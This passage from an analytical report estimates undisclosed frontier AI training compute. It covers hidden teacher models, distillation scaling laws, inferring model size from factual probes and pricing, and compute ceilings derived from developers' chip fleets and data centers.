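Chips were also scarce. If GPT-5 had followed the historical pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. By You's estimates, such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. The company would have had to use about half of them for three months while also serving customers and running experiments, which You called "pretty irresponsible". The same shortage makes it unlikely that OpenAI trained a secret teacher of that size for GPT-5.

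### Does the rival explanation hold up?

Epoch's account has the advantage of not assuming an unseen model, and it also fits other companies. Epoch found that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. The models with the most compute were often not the best. Behemoth, for example, used more than most of them but did not clearly beat its rivals' best models on benchmarks.

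However, the evidence on GPT-5 is indirect. Epoch gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5 and says only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more. In a footnote, it also allows that OpenAI could have distilled a larger model into a smaller one if it was worried about running costs. GPT-5 could therefore have gained from both better post-training and the outputs of a larger teacher model.

If GPT-5 had a teacher, GPT-4.5 is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI had already paid to train it. OpenAI's undercount factor would then stay the same, because GPT-4.5 is in the dataset. The factor would rise only if the teacher were larger than GPT-4.5 and unknown to the public. Post-training alone could account for GPT-5's smaller size, so that size is weak evidence of such a teacher.

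Epoch asks, but does not settle, whether a smaller model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generates training data for it. The answer could reverse the finding that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 had written some of GPT-5's training data, and its training run were counted in full, GPT-5's total would exceed GPT-4.5's because it would include it, though GPT-4.5 would still be the largest single run.

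Epoch expected the drop to be temporary. If post-training compute grew tenfold every four months and pre-training stayed the same, post-training would close a hundredfold gap in about eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take nearly as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The prediction cannot yet be checked against public figures, because the dataset has so little on closed models from 2026.

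### The months before GPT-4.5 came out

GPT-4.5 is another case in which the undercount lasted only until release. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model from about May to about September 2024. The public learned how much compute it used only after its release in February 2025, so the public record omitted the finished model for about five months.

How much this mattered depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, on which Epoch's sources differ. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently based on benchmark scores. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending uses hardware instead, because Epoch considers that evidence better. It estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

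An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilisation, the low values of 40,000 GPUs and 90 days give 40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two high values give about 4.3 × 10²⁶. The figure on the list is below this range, and higher utilisation would widen the gap.

Going by Epoch's current figures, the largest recorded run at the end of 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The undercount factor for the field at that time was therefore:

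| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Factor at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |
| Hardware, low values | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Hardware, high values | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 |

These factors would be higher if another company had already finished an even larger run without announcing it. The calculation uses today's figures for both models, and the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is also uncertain.

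Grok-3 came out in the same month as GPT-4.5 and raised the recorded frontier to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5 therefore probably never appeared as the largest run on the chart, though it may have been the largest in the world for several months. No teacher was involved, and an ordinary delay between training and release was enough to make the recorded frontier wrong by somewhere between a third and a factor of nine.

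### Runs that nobody disclosed

Each of these models became known because someone had a reason to talk about it. Meta used Behemoth to promote Scout and Maverick. Anthropic needed partners for its cybersecurity program, and OpenAI wanted to show its mathematical results. Journalists reported what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to sell it. A company that trains a model only to teach other models, and never plans to release it, has fewer reasons to mention it and some reasons to keep it secret.

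The known cases are weak evidence of how many large teachers remain hidden, because they do not show what share companies disclose. If companies disclosed half of their large teachers, one known case such as Behemoth would suggest about one hidden teacher. If they disclosed one in ten, it would suggest about nine. Disclosed teachers may also differ in size from hidden ones. Meta announced Behemoth during training and hoped to release it, so it is a poor guide to teachers that developers never intended to release.

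## Inferring a teacher from the released model

When a company does not disclose a teacher model, outsiders can still study the released student by testing it, timing its answers and looking up its price. These measurements give rough estimates of the student's capability, parameter count and relationship to other models. None of them measures the teacher directly, so estimating the teacher's compute also requires a theory of how much a student gains from a teacher.

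### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4o, its staff first collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute they know. For each benchmark they then fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises with compute and levels off near the top score. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log₁₀ C − m)))

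where C is the training compute, m marks the compute at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets the steepness. Solving for C gives the compute that corresponds to a given score:

log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Epoch uses many benchmarks because any single score can be unusually high or low. It cross-validates the estimates by holding out some scores and checking that the results stay reasonable, then combines the estimates with whatever it knows about the developer's chips.

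The estimate is least precise for the strongest models, because their scores are close to the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. If accuracy follows a sigmoid that rises at that rate at its steepest point, moving from 50% to 52% corresponds to about 1.5 times as much compute, while moving from 95% to 97% corresponds to about 13 times as much.

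The choice of reference models also matters, because recent models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute. A curve fitted to old models would therefore overestimate a new model's compute. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses only Llama 3, fitting its trend to eight text-only models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. It assumes that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and finds that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the extended trend.

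The hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5 are 1.5 to 7 times Epoch's listed figure, which apparently comes from benchmarks. This is only one case, and the hardware range is also uncertain, but an error of that size would be enough to change which model counts as the largest.

Epoch warns against using these imputed figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the imputation already assumes a relationship between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this problem by putting scores from many benchmarks on one scale without assuming any link between compute and performance. The scale can rank models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but it does not convert those ranks into FLOP.

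For a distilled model, the curve gives the compute that direct training with the reference models' methods would have needed to reach the same score. The student normally used less than that, because it learned from its teacher's outputs as well as from ordinary text. The teacher normally used more, because a small student rarely matches its teacher. If OpenAI distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, Epoch's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is probably too high for GPT-4o's own run and too low for the teacher's.

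### The distillation scaling law

How far the three figures lie apart depends on how much a teacher helps. Busbridge and colleagues measured this by training models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, on which lower is better. From 73 ordinary training runs they obtained a formula for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

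L(N, D) = 1.220 + (3355 / N^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431)^0.452

The loss falls towards a floor of 1.220 as the model and its data grow. A further 697 distillation runs gave a second formula, for the loss of a student:

L(S) = L(T) + L(T)^−2.549 × (1 + (L(T) / (1.315 × L(0)))^11.1)^−47.0 × (2243 / N(S)^0.321 + 24181 / D(S)^0.637)^0.764

L(T) is the teacher's loss, and L(0) is the loss the student would have reached on the same number of tokens without a teacher, given by the first formula. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket reduces the penalty when the student is larger or sees more tokens, and the middle bracket nearly removes it when the teacher is weak enough to imitate easily. Both formulas match the measured losses to within about 1%.

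The second formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size or number of training tokens. In the experiments, two teachers with the same loss taught equally well, regardless of how much compute each had used. An outsider who worked out the teacher's exact loss would therefore still know only the minimum compute needed to reach that loss.

Beyond some point, improving the teacher raises a small student's loss, because the student cannot match the teacher's predictions. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They also found that direct training catches up with distillation once the student has enough tokens, and always does at least as well when the compute budget includes the teacher's training.

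Their best plan for students of about 10 billion parameters or more, with a total of at least 10²⁵ FLOP, divides the compute about equally between training the teacher, running it and training the student. A company that followed this plan would have a teacher run about as large as the student's, so hiding it would hardly change the company's largest recorded run. For smaller students, the share for training the teacher is even smaller. Meta's Behemoth, which took 13 to 23 times as much compute as its students, does not fit this plan, but Meta also meant to release it. A very large hidden teacher is therefore more likely to have had some other purpose, or many students.

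### Working backwards from student to teacher

Suppose a student has one billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The first formula predicts a loss of 2.37 if the student had no teacher. An outsider measures a loss of 2.27 and suspects distillation.

To reach 2.27 by direct training, a model of this size would need about 64 billion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is the quantity that the benchmark method tries to estimate, and it is about three times what the student used. To find the teacher, one looks for the values of L(T) that make the second formula equal 2.27, and then uses the first formula to find the cheapest run that reaches each of them:

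| Teacher's loss | Least compute to train the teacher (FLOP) | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 2.29 |
| 1.95 | 1.5 × 10²² | 2.27 |
| 1.72 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 2.25 |
| 1.57 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.27 |
| 1.50 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.29 |

Two different teachers give the student exactly its observed loss. One, with a loss of 1.95, is a good match for the student. The other, with a loss of 1.57, is so strong that the student learns less from it than it would from a weaker teacher. The stronger of the two needs more than 2,000 times as much compute as the other.

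Given the formula's 1% error, every teacher in the table fits, as does any teacher between them, and their compute ranges over a factor of about 180,000. Across the table, the student's loss changes by only 0.04, while the teacher's changes by 0.60. Under the first formula, the teacher's minimum compute scales as (L(T) − 1.22)^−10.6, so cutting the part of its loss above the floor by a tenth takes about three times as much compute.

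Most of that range lies outside the experiments. The first formula predicts a loss of about 1.89 for the largest model in the study, trained on the most tokens. Limiting the teacher to losses between 2.10 and 1.90 leaves a range of 2.1 × 10²¹ to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 15. This is the best case, because it assumes the outsider knows the student's size, token count and loss, and has a formula fitted to models trained in the same way.

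### Extending the law to frontier models

None of this holds for a frontier model. Behemoth has 23 times as many active parameters as the largest model in the study and trained on nearly 60 times as many tokens. The coefficients come from one dataset of English web pages, whereas frontier models also train on code, other languages and images. The students in the experiments learned only from the teacher's full list of probabilities. Companies also train students on ordinary text and text written by the teacher, and then post-train them.

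The Llama 4 models allow a rough test of the extrapolation. With Maverick's 17 billion active parameters and 22 trillion tokens, the first formula gives a loss of 1.76. With Behemoth as its teacher, the second formula also gives 1.76. By these formulas, the teacher made no difference, because Maverick saw so many tokens that direct training would have reached the same loss. Meta, however, credited Behemoth with a substantial improvement. The formulas may fail at this scale, or the benefit may appear in answers to users' questions rather than in next-token prediction. Either way, measuring Maverick's loss would not have revealed Behemoth.

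An outsider would also struggle to measure the loss. Doing so requires the model's probabilities for every token of a test text, which an outsider can compute for a downloadable model but closed services rarely provide in full. Post-training also changes those probabilities.

### Estimating how many parameters the model has

Knowing a student model's size would help researchers distinguish good training from a large training run. Companies do not publish this size for most closed models, so researchers infer it from the model's knowledge, its cost and how the company serves it.

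*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. Reasoning doesn't help with such questions, so a model must have stored the answer, and storage takes parameters. After removing 89 faulty questions, Li scored 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, so a closed model's accuracy can be used to estimate its size.

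Li checked the line by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the other 92. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For closed models, the method gives estimates of about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and about 3 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models used to fit the line include only two sizes at about a trillion parameters or more, so the largest estimates are less certain than these intervals suggest.

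Post-training can shift the estimates by more than the stated error. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%, a gap that would make Sonnet 4 look more than 20 times smaller. On one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for 3.7 Sonnet, so Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Letting a model reason before it answers raises the estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points this way, which would make it look about 12 times larger.

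Two independent reviewers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) that the frontier estimates in an earlier version of Li's paper depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers, and that the code did not score the levels as the paper described. Li has since dropped the penalty. A commenter on the reviewers' post asked whether the method would overestimate a student distilled from a larger teacher. Another replied that it should not, because distillation doesn't give a small model more room to memorise.

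Li's results include one known student of a known teacher, Llama 4 Scout, which Meta distilled from Behemoth. Scout has 109 billion parameters in total, but the estimate from its answers is about 18 billion. Li suspects that frequent refusals lowered the estimate, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives no sign that a teacher's knowledge inflates such estimates.

The method also estimates total parameters, while training compute depends on active parameters. The active share varies from about one in six for Scout to about one in eighteen for DeepSeek-R1. Even a perfect size estimate does not give a compute figure without this share and the number of training tokens.

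Prices are more direct evidence of the number of active parameters, because reading a prompt takes one forward pass per token. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 60% of that and costs $2 an hour. A model with one trillion active parameters would then need 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to read a million tokens, which takes about 56 minutes and costs about $1.85. If the company charges $5 per million tokens and doesn't sell at a loss, the model has at most 2.7 trillion active parameters. At a 50% margin it has about 1.4 trillion, and at a 90% margin about 270 billion.

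Margins are rarely public, and the cost of writing an answer is harder to model because it depends on memory speed and on how many users share a chip. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. Price cuts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.5, and a smaller model, better chips or a lower margin would each explain the cut. Li's question-based estimates are 850 to 900 billion parameters for both models. These estimates fit the price cut only if Opus 4.5 has fewer active parameters for the same total, or if Anthropic's costs or margin fell.

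The hardware used to serve a released model limits its size. To make a model answer quickly, a company normally keeps all of its parameters in the fast memory of one closely connected group of chips. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has about 21 terabytes of this memory. At one byte per parameter, with half the memory kept free for users' conversations, one rack can hold a model of about 10 trillion parameters. The limit for a teacher may be much higher, because no users are waiting for its answers. The company can spread it over several racks and accept slow output.

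### Which models share a pre-training run

Li also tests whether two products come from the same large training run by comparing their answers to questions that both get wrong. Unrelated models seldom give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. The median share of identical errors is zero for models from different companies, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both missed.

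Li takes a share of common errors of 30% or more as a sign that two models have the same base, and a share below 10% as a sign of separate training. A share between these thresholds may mean that one model descends from the other through further training or distillation. The test gives the right result for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic described as a model and its post-training update. They shared 89% of their errors, though that figure rests on only nine questions. Every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 fell below 10%, which suggests repeated retraining, but Li cautions that outsiders cannot confirm this for closed models.

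High overlap can also occur between models from different companies. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its errors with each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Li takes this to mean that ERNIE 4.5 was trained on text from a mixture of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 shared 38% of 21 errors, a sample Li considers too small to rule out an innocent explanation.

The test needs answers from both models, so it cannot compare a student with a teacher that the company never released. At most, it can find two released models that share errors found in no other known model. A shared hidden teacher would produce that pattern, but so would a shared base model or shared training data.

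Another clue is the date when a model's knowledge of events ends, which depends on when its training text ends. Models whose knowledge ends in the same weeks may share a pre-training run. A tester can estimate the date by writing multiple-choice questions about events on each day and seeing when the model's accuracy drops to the level of guessing. One such quiz placed Claude Opus 4.7 and several later Anthropic models at about the same point, near the end of 2025. This fits Li's result that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 never gave the same wrong answer on the 15 questions both missed, which suggests that Anthropic did a new pre-training run between them.

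Developers' published cutoff dates are the only check on these quizzes, and they can differ from the quiz results. The bigger problem is that a teacher and its student may have the same cutoff because the company trained both on the same text. A shared cutoff could therefore come from one large run behind several products or from several runs of different sizes. A student can also learn about later events from text a newer teacher wrote, in which case its apparent cutoff partly reflects the teacher's.

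Evidence of shared runs is more useful for avoiding double counting than for finding teachers, because it does not show whether the company also trained a larger model on the same data.

### Is high capability evidence of a teacher?

Distillation produces small models that perform like much larger ones, but ordinary progress does too. Among the open models that Li compared, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about two percentage points a month at a fixed size, or 24 points a year, but models of a given size barely improved on the factual questions. Earlier research estimated that reasoning capability per parameter doubled every three and a half months, or grew about elevenfold a year. A new model that matches a year-old model eleven times its size therefore reflects only the ordinary rate of progress.

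To raise suspicion of a hidden teacher, a model would have to outperform other models released at the same time, but several other things can produce that advantage. The largest is training on reasoning problems, which Epoch thinks can replace about nine-tenths of the pre-training compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* also lists better or longer texts late in training, practice on synthetic instructions, and feedback from people and other models. It credits these with letting GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet match or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size. Tools can also raise a score without extra training, for instance when a model looks up facts with a search engine or runs code to check its arithmetic, so Li left such results out when comparing benchmarks.

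Some of these explanations overlap with having a teacher, since synthetic instructions written by a stronger model are distillation in the looser sense. Epoch AI found that recent models, including Phi-4, beat older ones trained with equal compute, and attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. Phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, so some of that progress came from a teacher.

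Comparing a model with the trend is less informative because many of the models that define the trend had teachers of their own. If every large developer trained a hidden teacher and distilled it, their products would all improve together, and this would look like rapid algorithmic progress to outsiders. The comparison can detect only a company that relies on teachers more than its rivals do.

High capability for a model's size is therefore only weak evidence of a hidden teacher. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a large undisclosed teacher, and that a surprisingly strong small model would appear 80% of the time if it does and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing such a model would then raise their estimate to about 29%. The increase should be smaller still for a company that could have learned from a public model or a rival's, as MiniMax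 allegedly did.

If other evidence shows that a company had its own teacher, the student's scores can be used to estimate a rough minimum for the teacher's training compute. A teacher normally has to be better than its student, so it should have needed at least as much compute as training a model directly to the student's scores, provided that the teacher's training was no more efficient than that of the reference models. The scores don't set a maximum, because a mediocre student may have had an enormous teacher that it could not match. A maximum can only come from the company's supply of chips.

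## Inferring hidden runs from clusters and chips

A secret training run uses as much chip time as a published one of the same size, and the chips are hard to hide because a large cluster costs billions of dollars, draws as much power as a city and fills buildings that satellites can photograph. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company had can estimate the largest run it could have made, even if the company disclosed nothing about it.

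### The ceiling for one cluster

As in the ImageGPT estimate, the calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the duration of the run. To find a ceiling for a run of unknown size, it uses all the chips the company could have put into a single run and the longest time it would plausibly have kept them there.

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 35% utilisation could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest recorded run. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 90 days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total is 100,000 × 990 trillion × 7.776 million × 0.35.

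The assumed 35% is close to what Meta achieved with Llama 4, whose reported speed per chip would give 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a lower utilisation of 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after each restart. The same 100,000 H100s would deliver 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 18% and 3.8 × 10²⁶ at 50%, the top of the range that Epoch considers typical. A strict ceiling should use 50%, because its purpose is to rule out what is impossible. The figures below use 35%, so a very efficient developer could exceed them by about 40%.

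### How many chips the developers have

Companies rarely publish their chip counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates these counts for five developers at the end of 2025. The estimates cover the chips each developer could use, including rented ones, and leave out chips that a parent company used for other purposes. Epoch expresses the counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100.

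| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is based on the company's disclosed power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how staff convert gigawatts into chips. They assume that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip types as Nvidia's sales, with an installation delay of half a quarter to two quarters. They then divide the power by what each type draws in a data center. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other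 equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts divided by 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 1,090 watts each, as expected for a fleet that mixes the two generations. The shift to newer chips is also why a threefold rise in power produced a fourfold rise in computing capacity.

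The main uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by a gigawatt. Epoch gives a 90% probability that the company counted only the power of its computing equipment. If it also counted cooling and other overheads, the power available for chips would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. As a check, Epoch estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 from the cloud bill and about 385,000 from the power figure.

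The other estimates rest on weaker evidence. For Anthropic, Epoch starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That figure has some independent support, since the Project Rainier campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch estimates how many chips the parent company has, then guesses that about half go to the AI division. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centers near Memphis, although Epoch's documentation now gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000.

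### One run on half of OpenAI's chips

OpenAI divided its computing capacity about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it had put the entire research half, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, into one 90-day run at 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch's interval for the number of chips gives a range of 1.7 to 2.9 × 10²⁷.

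OpenAI's true maximum was probably lower. The company did not have 1.74 million H100-equivalents for all of those 90 days. At the year's growth rate, it would have had about 1.2 million at the start of October, and using half the average for the period gives 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The research half also has to cover experiments, which normally use most of it. Epoch's figures count available chips, including any that were idle, and OpenAI's chips were spread over several cloud providers and at least two generations of hardware.

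GPT-4.5 is a check on the assumption that a training run uses half the company's fleet. Interpolating between the year-end estimates gives OpenAI about 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. Epoch estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, or between a fifth and a half of that fleet. Half therefore looks like the upper end of what OpenAI has been willing to commit to one run.

On the same assumptions, the other developers' ceilings are 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Google DeepMind, 1.6 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic, 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Meta and 8 × 10²⁶ for SpaceXAI. All exceed the estimate for Grok 4, so chip supply does not rule out a hidden record-breaking run at any of the five companies.

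Google and Meta could also exceed these figures by moving chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and half of those could complete a run of 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Such a run would be physically possible but expensive, because Google would have to take many of the chips from cloud customers and from products such as search and advertising.

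Comparing chip-hours avoids the assumption about utilisation. Half of OpenAI's fleet for 90 days is about 1.9 billion H100-hours, nearly eight times the 246 million that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. The ratio in FLOP is only about five because Epoch's two figures for Grok 4 imply a utilisation of 57%. At that utilisation, OpenAI's ceiling would be 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Longer runs

The 90-day run length is a convention, and runs are getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×) across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

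There is an economic limit to this growth. A company that starts a long run commits itself to the chips and methods it has on the first day, while a rival that waits can start with better ones. Suppose the company needs a finished model by a fixed date. If it waits for a time s before it starts, and a chip-day becomes g times more productive each year, the run achieves an amount proportional to

g^s × (T − s)

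where T is the time until the deadline. Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when the run lasts 1 / ln(g) years. Epoch estimates that hardware gives 1.35× as much performance per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by 3× a year. Together they make g about 4, so the best length is about 0.7 years. Epoch's own figure is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training times keep growing at the present rate, they will reach that limit around May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

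If OpenAI had given one run half of its fleet throughout the last 8.6 months of 2025, adding chips as they arrived, the total would have been about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about twice the ceiling for a run over the last 90 days of the year, even though the run would have lasted almost three times as long, because OpenAI had far fewer chips in spring than in December. Epoch thinks a developer can add new chips to a run in progress with some engineering effort.

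### The largest data centers

A developer finds it easiest to train a model within one site, where the chips can exchange data quickly, so the largest data center sets a more practical limit than the total fleet. Applied to whole sites, the 90-day calculation shows how fast that limit has risen:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Date | 90-day run at 35% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first phase (xAI) | 100,000 | September 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
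| Project Rainier, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 | End of 2025 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 | November 2026 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 | Expected by January 2028 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

The last two sizes come from Epoch AI, which lists Colossus 2 as the largest data center known. Size grew about 3.5× a year from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2 and would grow about 2.2× a year from there to Hyperion. However, one company can't necessarily use all of a site. SpaceX began renting the whole of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic in 2026, which lowered its own ceiling and raised Anthropic's.

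Developers have already trained models across more than one site. The online note *Multicluster training* says OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. It also describes a Microsoft network that links data centers in different regions for large training jobs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though the number of sites and the distance between them are not public.

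Training across several sites usually relies on data parallelism. Each site trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes so that the copies stay the same. The network has to carry those changes quickly enough that the chips do not spend long waiting. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a design for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber, and concluded that it was technically feasible. Ten gigawatts is more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* named Microsoft and Google among the companies building interconnected gigawatt-scale data centers. An outsider who treats the largest single site as a firm limit on the size of a run could therefore miss one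 spread over two or three sites.

### Failures and reinforcement learning

A ceiling also assumes that all the chip time contributes to the finished model. Hardware failures often interrupt training, and the restarts in the Beam report lowered the average speed to about a seventh below the steady speed. Design mistakes can waste more time. If a developer reserves a cluster for 90 days, finds a serious flaw after 30 and begins again, the final run has only 60 days left and its ceiling falls by a third. The abandoned month counts as research compute, but an outsider watching only the data center would see 90 days of continuous work.

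Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Much of the work is rollout, in which the model generates attempts at problems. Memory speed limits this stage, so much of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. Some attempts are also much longer than others, and in the simplest designs, chips that finish early wait for the slowest one.

This waiting can waste much of the chips' time. In *RollPacker* (2025), rollout took about 70% of each training step for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that on one workload chips spent an average of half their time waiting for the slowest worker. *TIDE* (2026) reports that such waiting wastes up to 30% of chip-hours. Using more chips does not necessarily help. In *RL in the Wild* (2025), rollout for a search task took longer on 128 chips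 (586 seconds) than on 64 (492 seconds).

These experiments used far fewer chips than a frontier run, and developers can avoid much of the waiting by letting training continue while slow attempts finish. The loss of utilisation at frontier scale is therefore uncertain. If, for example, the 100,000-chip cluster spent half of its 90 days on pre-training at 35% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 17.5%, the total would be 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter less than for pre-training alone. Since reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of training, ceilings based on pre-training speeds are likely to overstate compute by a growing margin.

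### Chip growth and recorded training compute

If chip supplies had grown much more slowly than recorded training compute, the recorded trend would soon have run out of hardware. They have grown at similar rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute of recorded frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's chips, 2023 to 2025 | About 4× |
| The world's stock of AI chips, 2025 | About 3× |
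| Computing capacity of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× |

If a company's fleet grows fourfold a year and its runs last 1.4 times as long each year, its largest run can grow about 5.6× a year without using a larger share of the company's chips. Developers like OpenAI therefore had enough hardware to stay on the recorded trend. OpenAI used a smaller share of its fleet for research in 2025 than in 2024, so its research chips grew somewhat more slowly than its whole fleet.

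Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's chip fleet grew about 17-fold, while the largest recorded training run grew tenfold, from 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra to about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. At 35% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 370,000 H100-equivalents. That was nearly all of OpenAI's fleet at the start of 2025, but only about a fifth of it at the end. Josh You's lower estimate of at least 200,000 chips for such a run implies that each chip does nearly twice as much work, so the run would take an even smaller share of the fleet.

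OpenAI's fleet probably kept growing through 2026. Epoch AI expected it to roughly quadruple again that year, partly because OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, three times its 2025 spending. At that rate, the company would have had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. The recorded trend pointed to a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, which would have needed about a quarter of those chips for 90 days. A chip shortage is therefore not enough to explain why the public record stops at Grok 4. Companies may still have preferred to use their new chips for customers, experiments or several medium-sized models.

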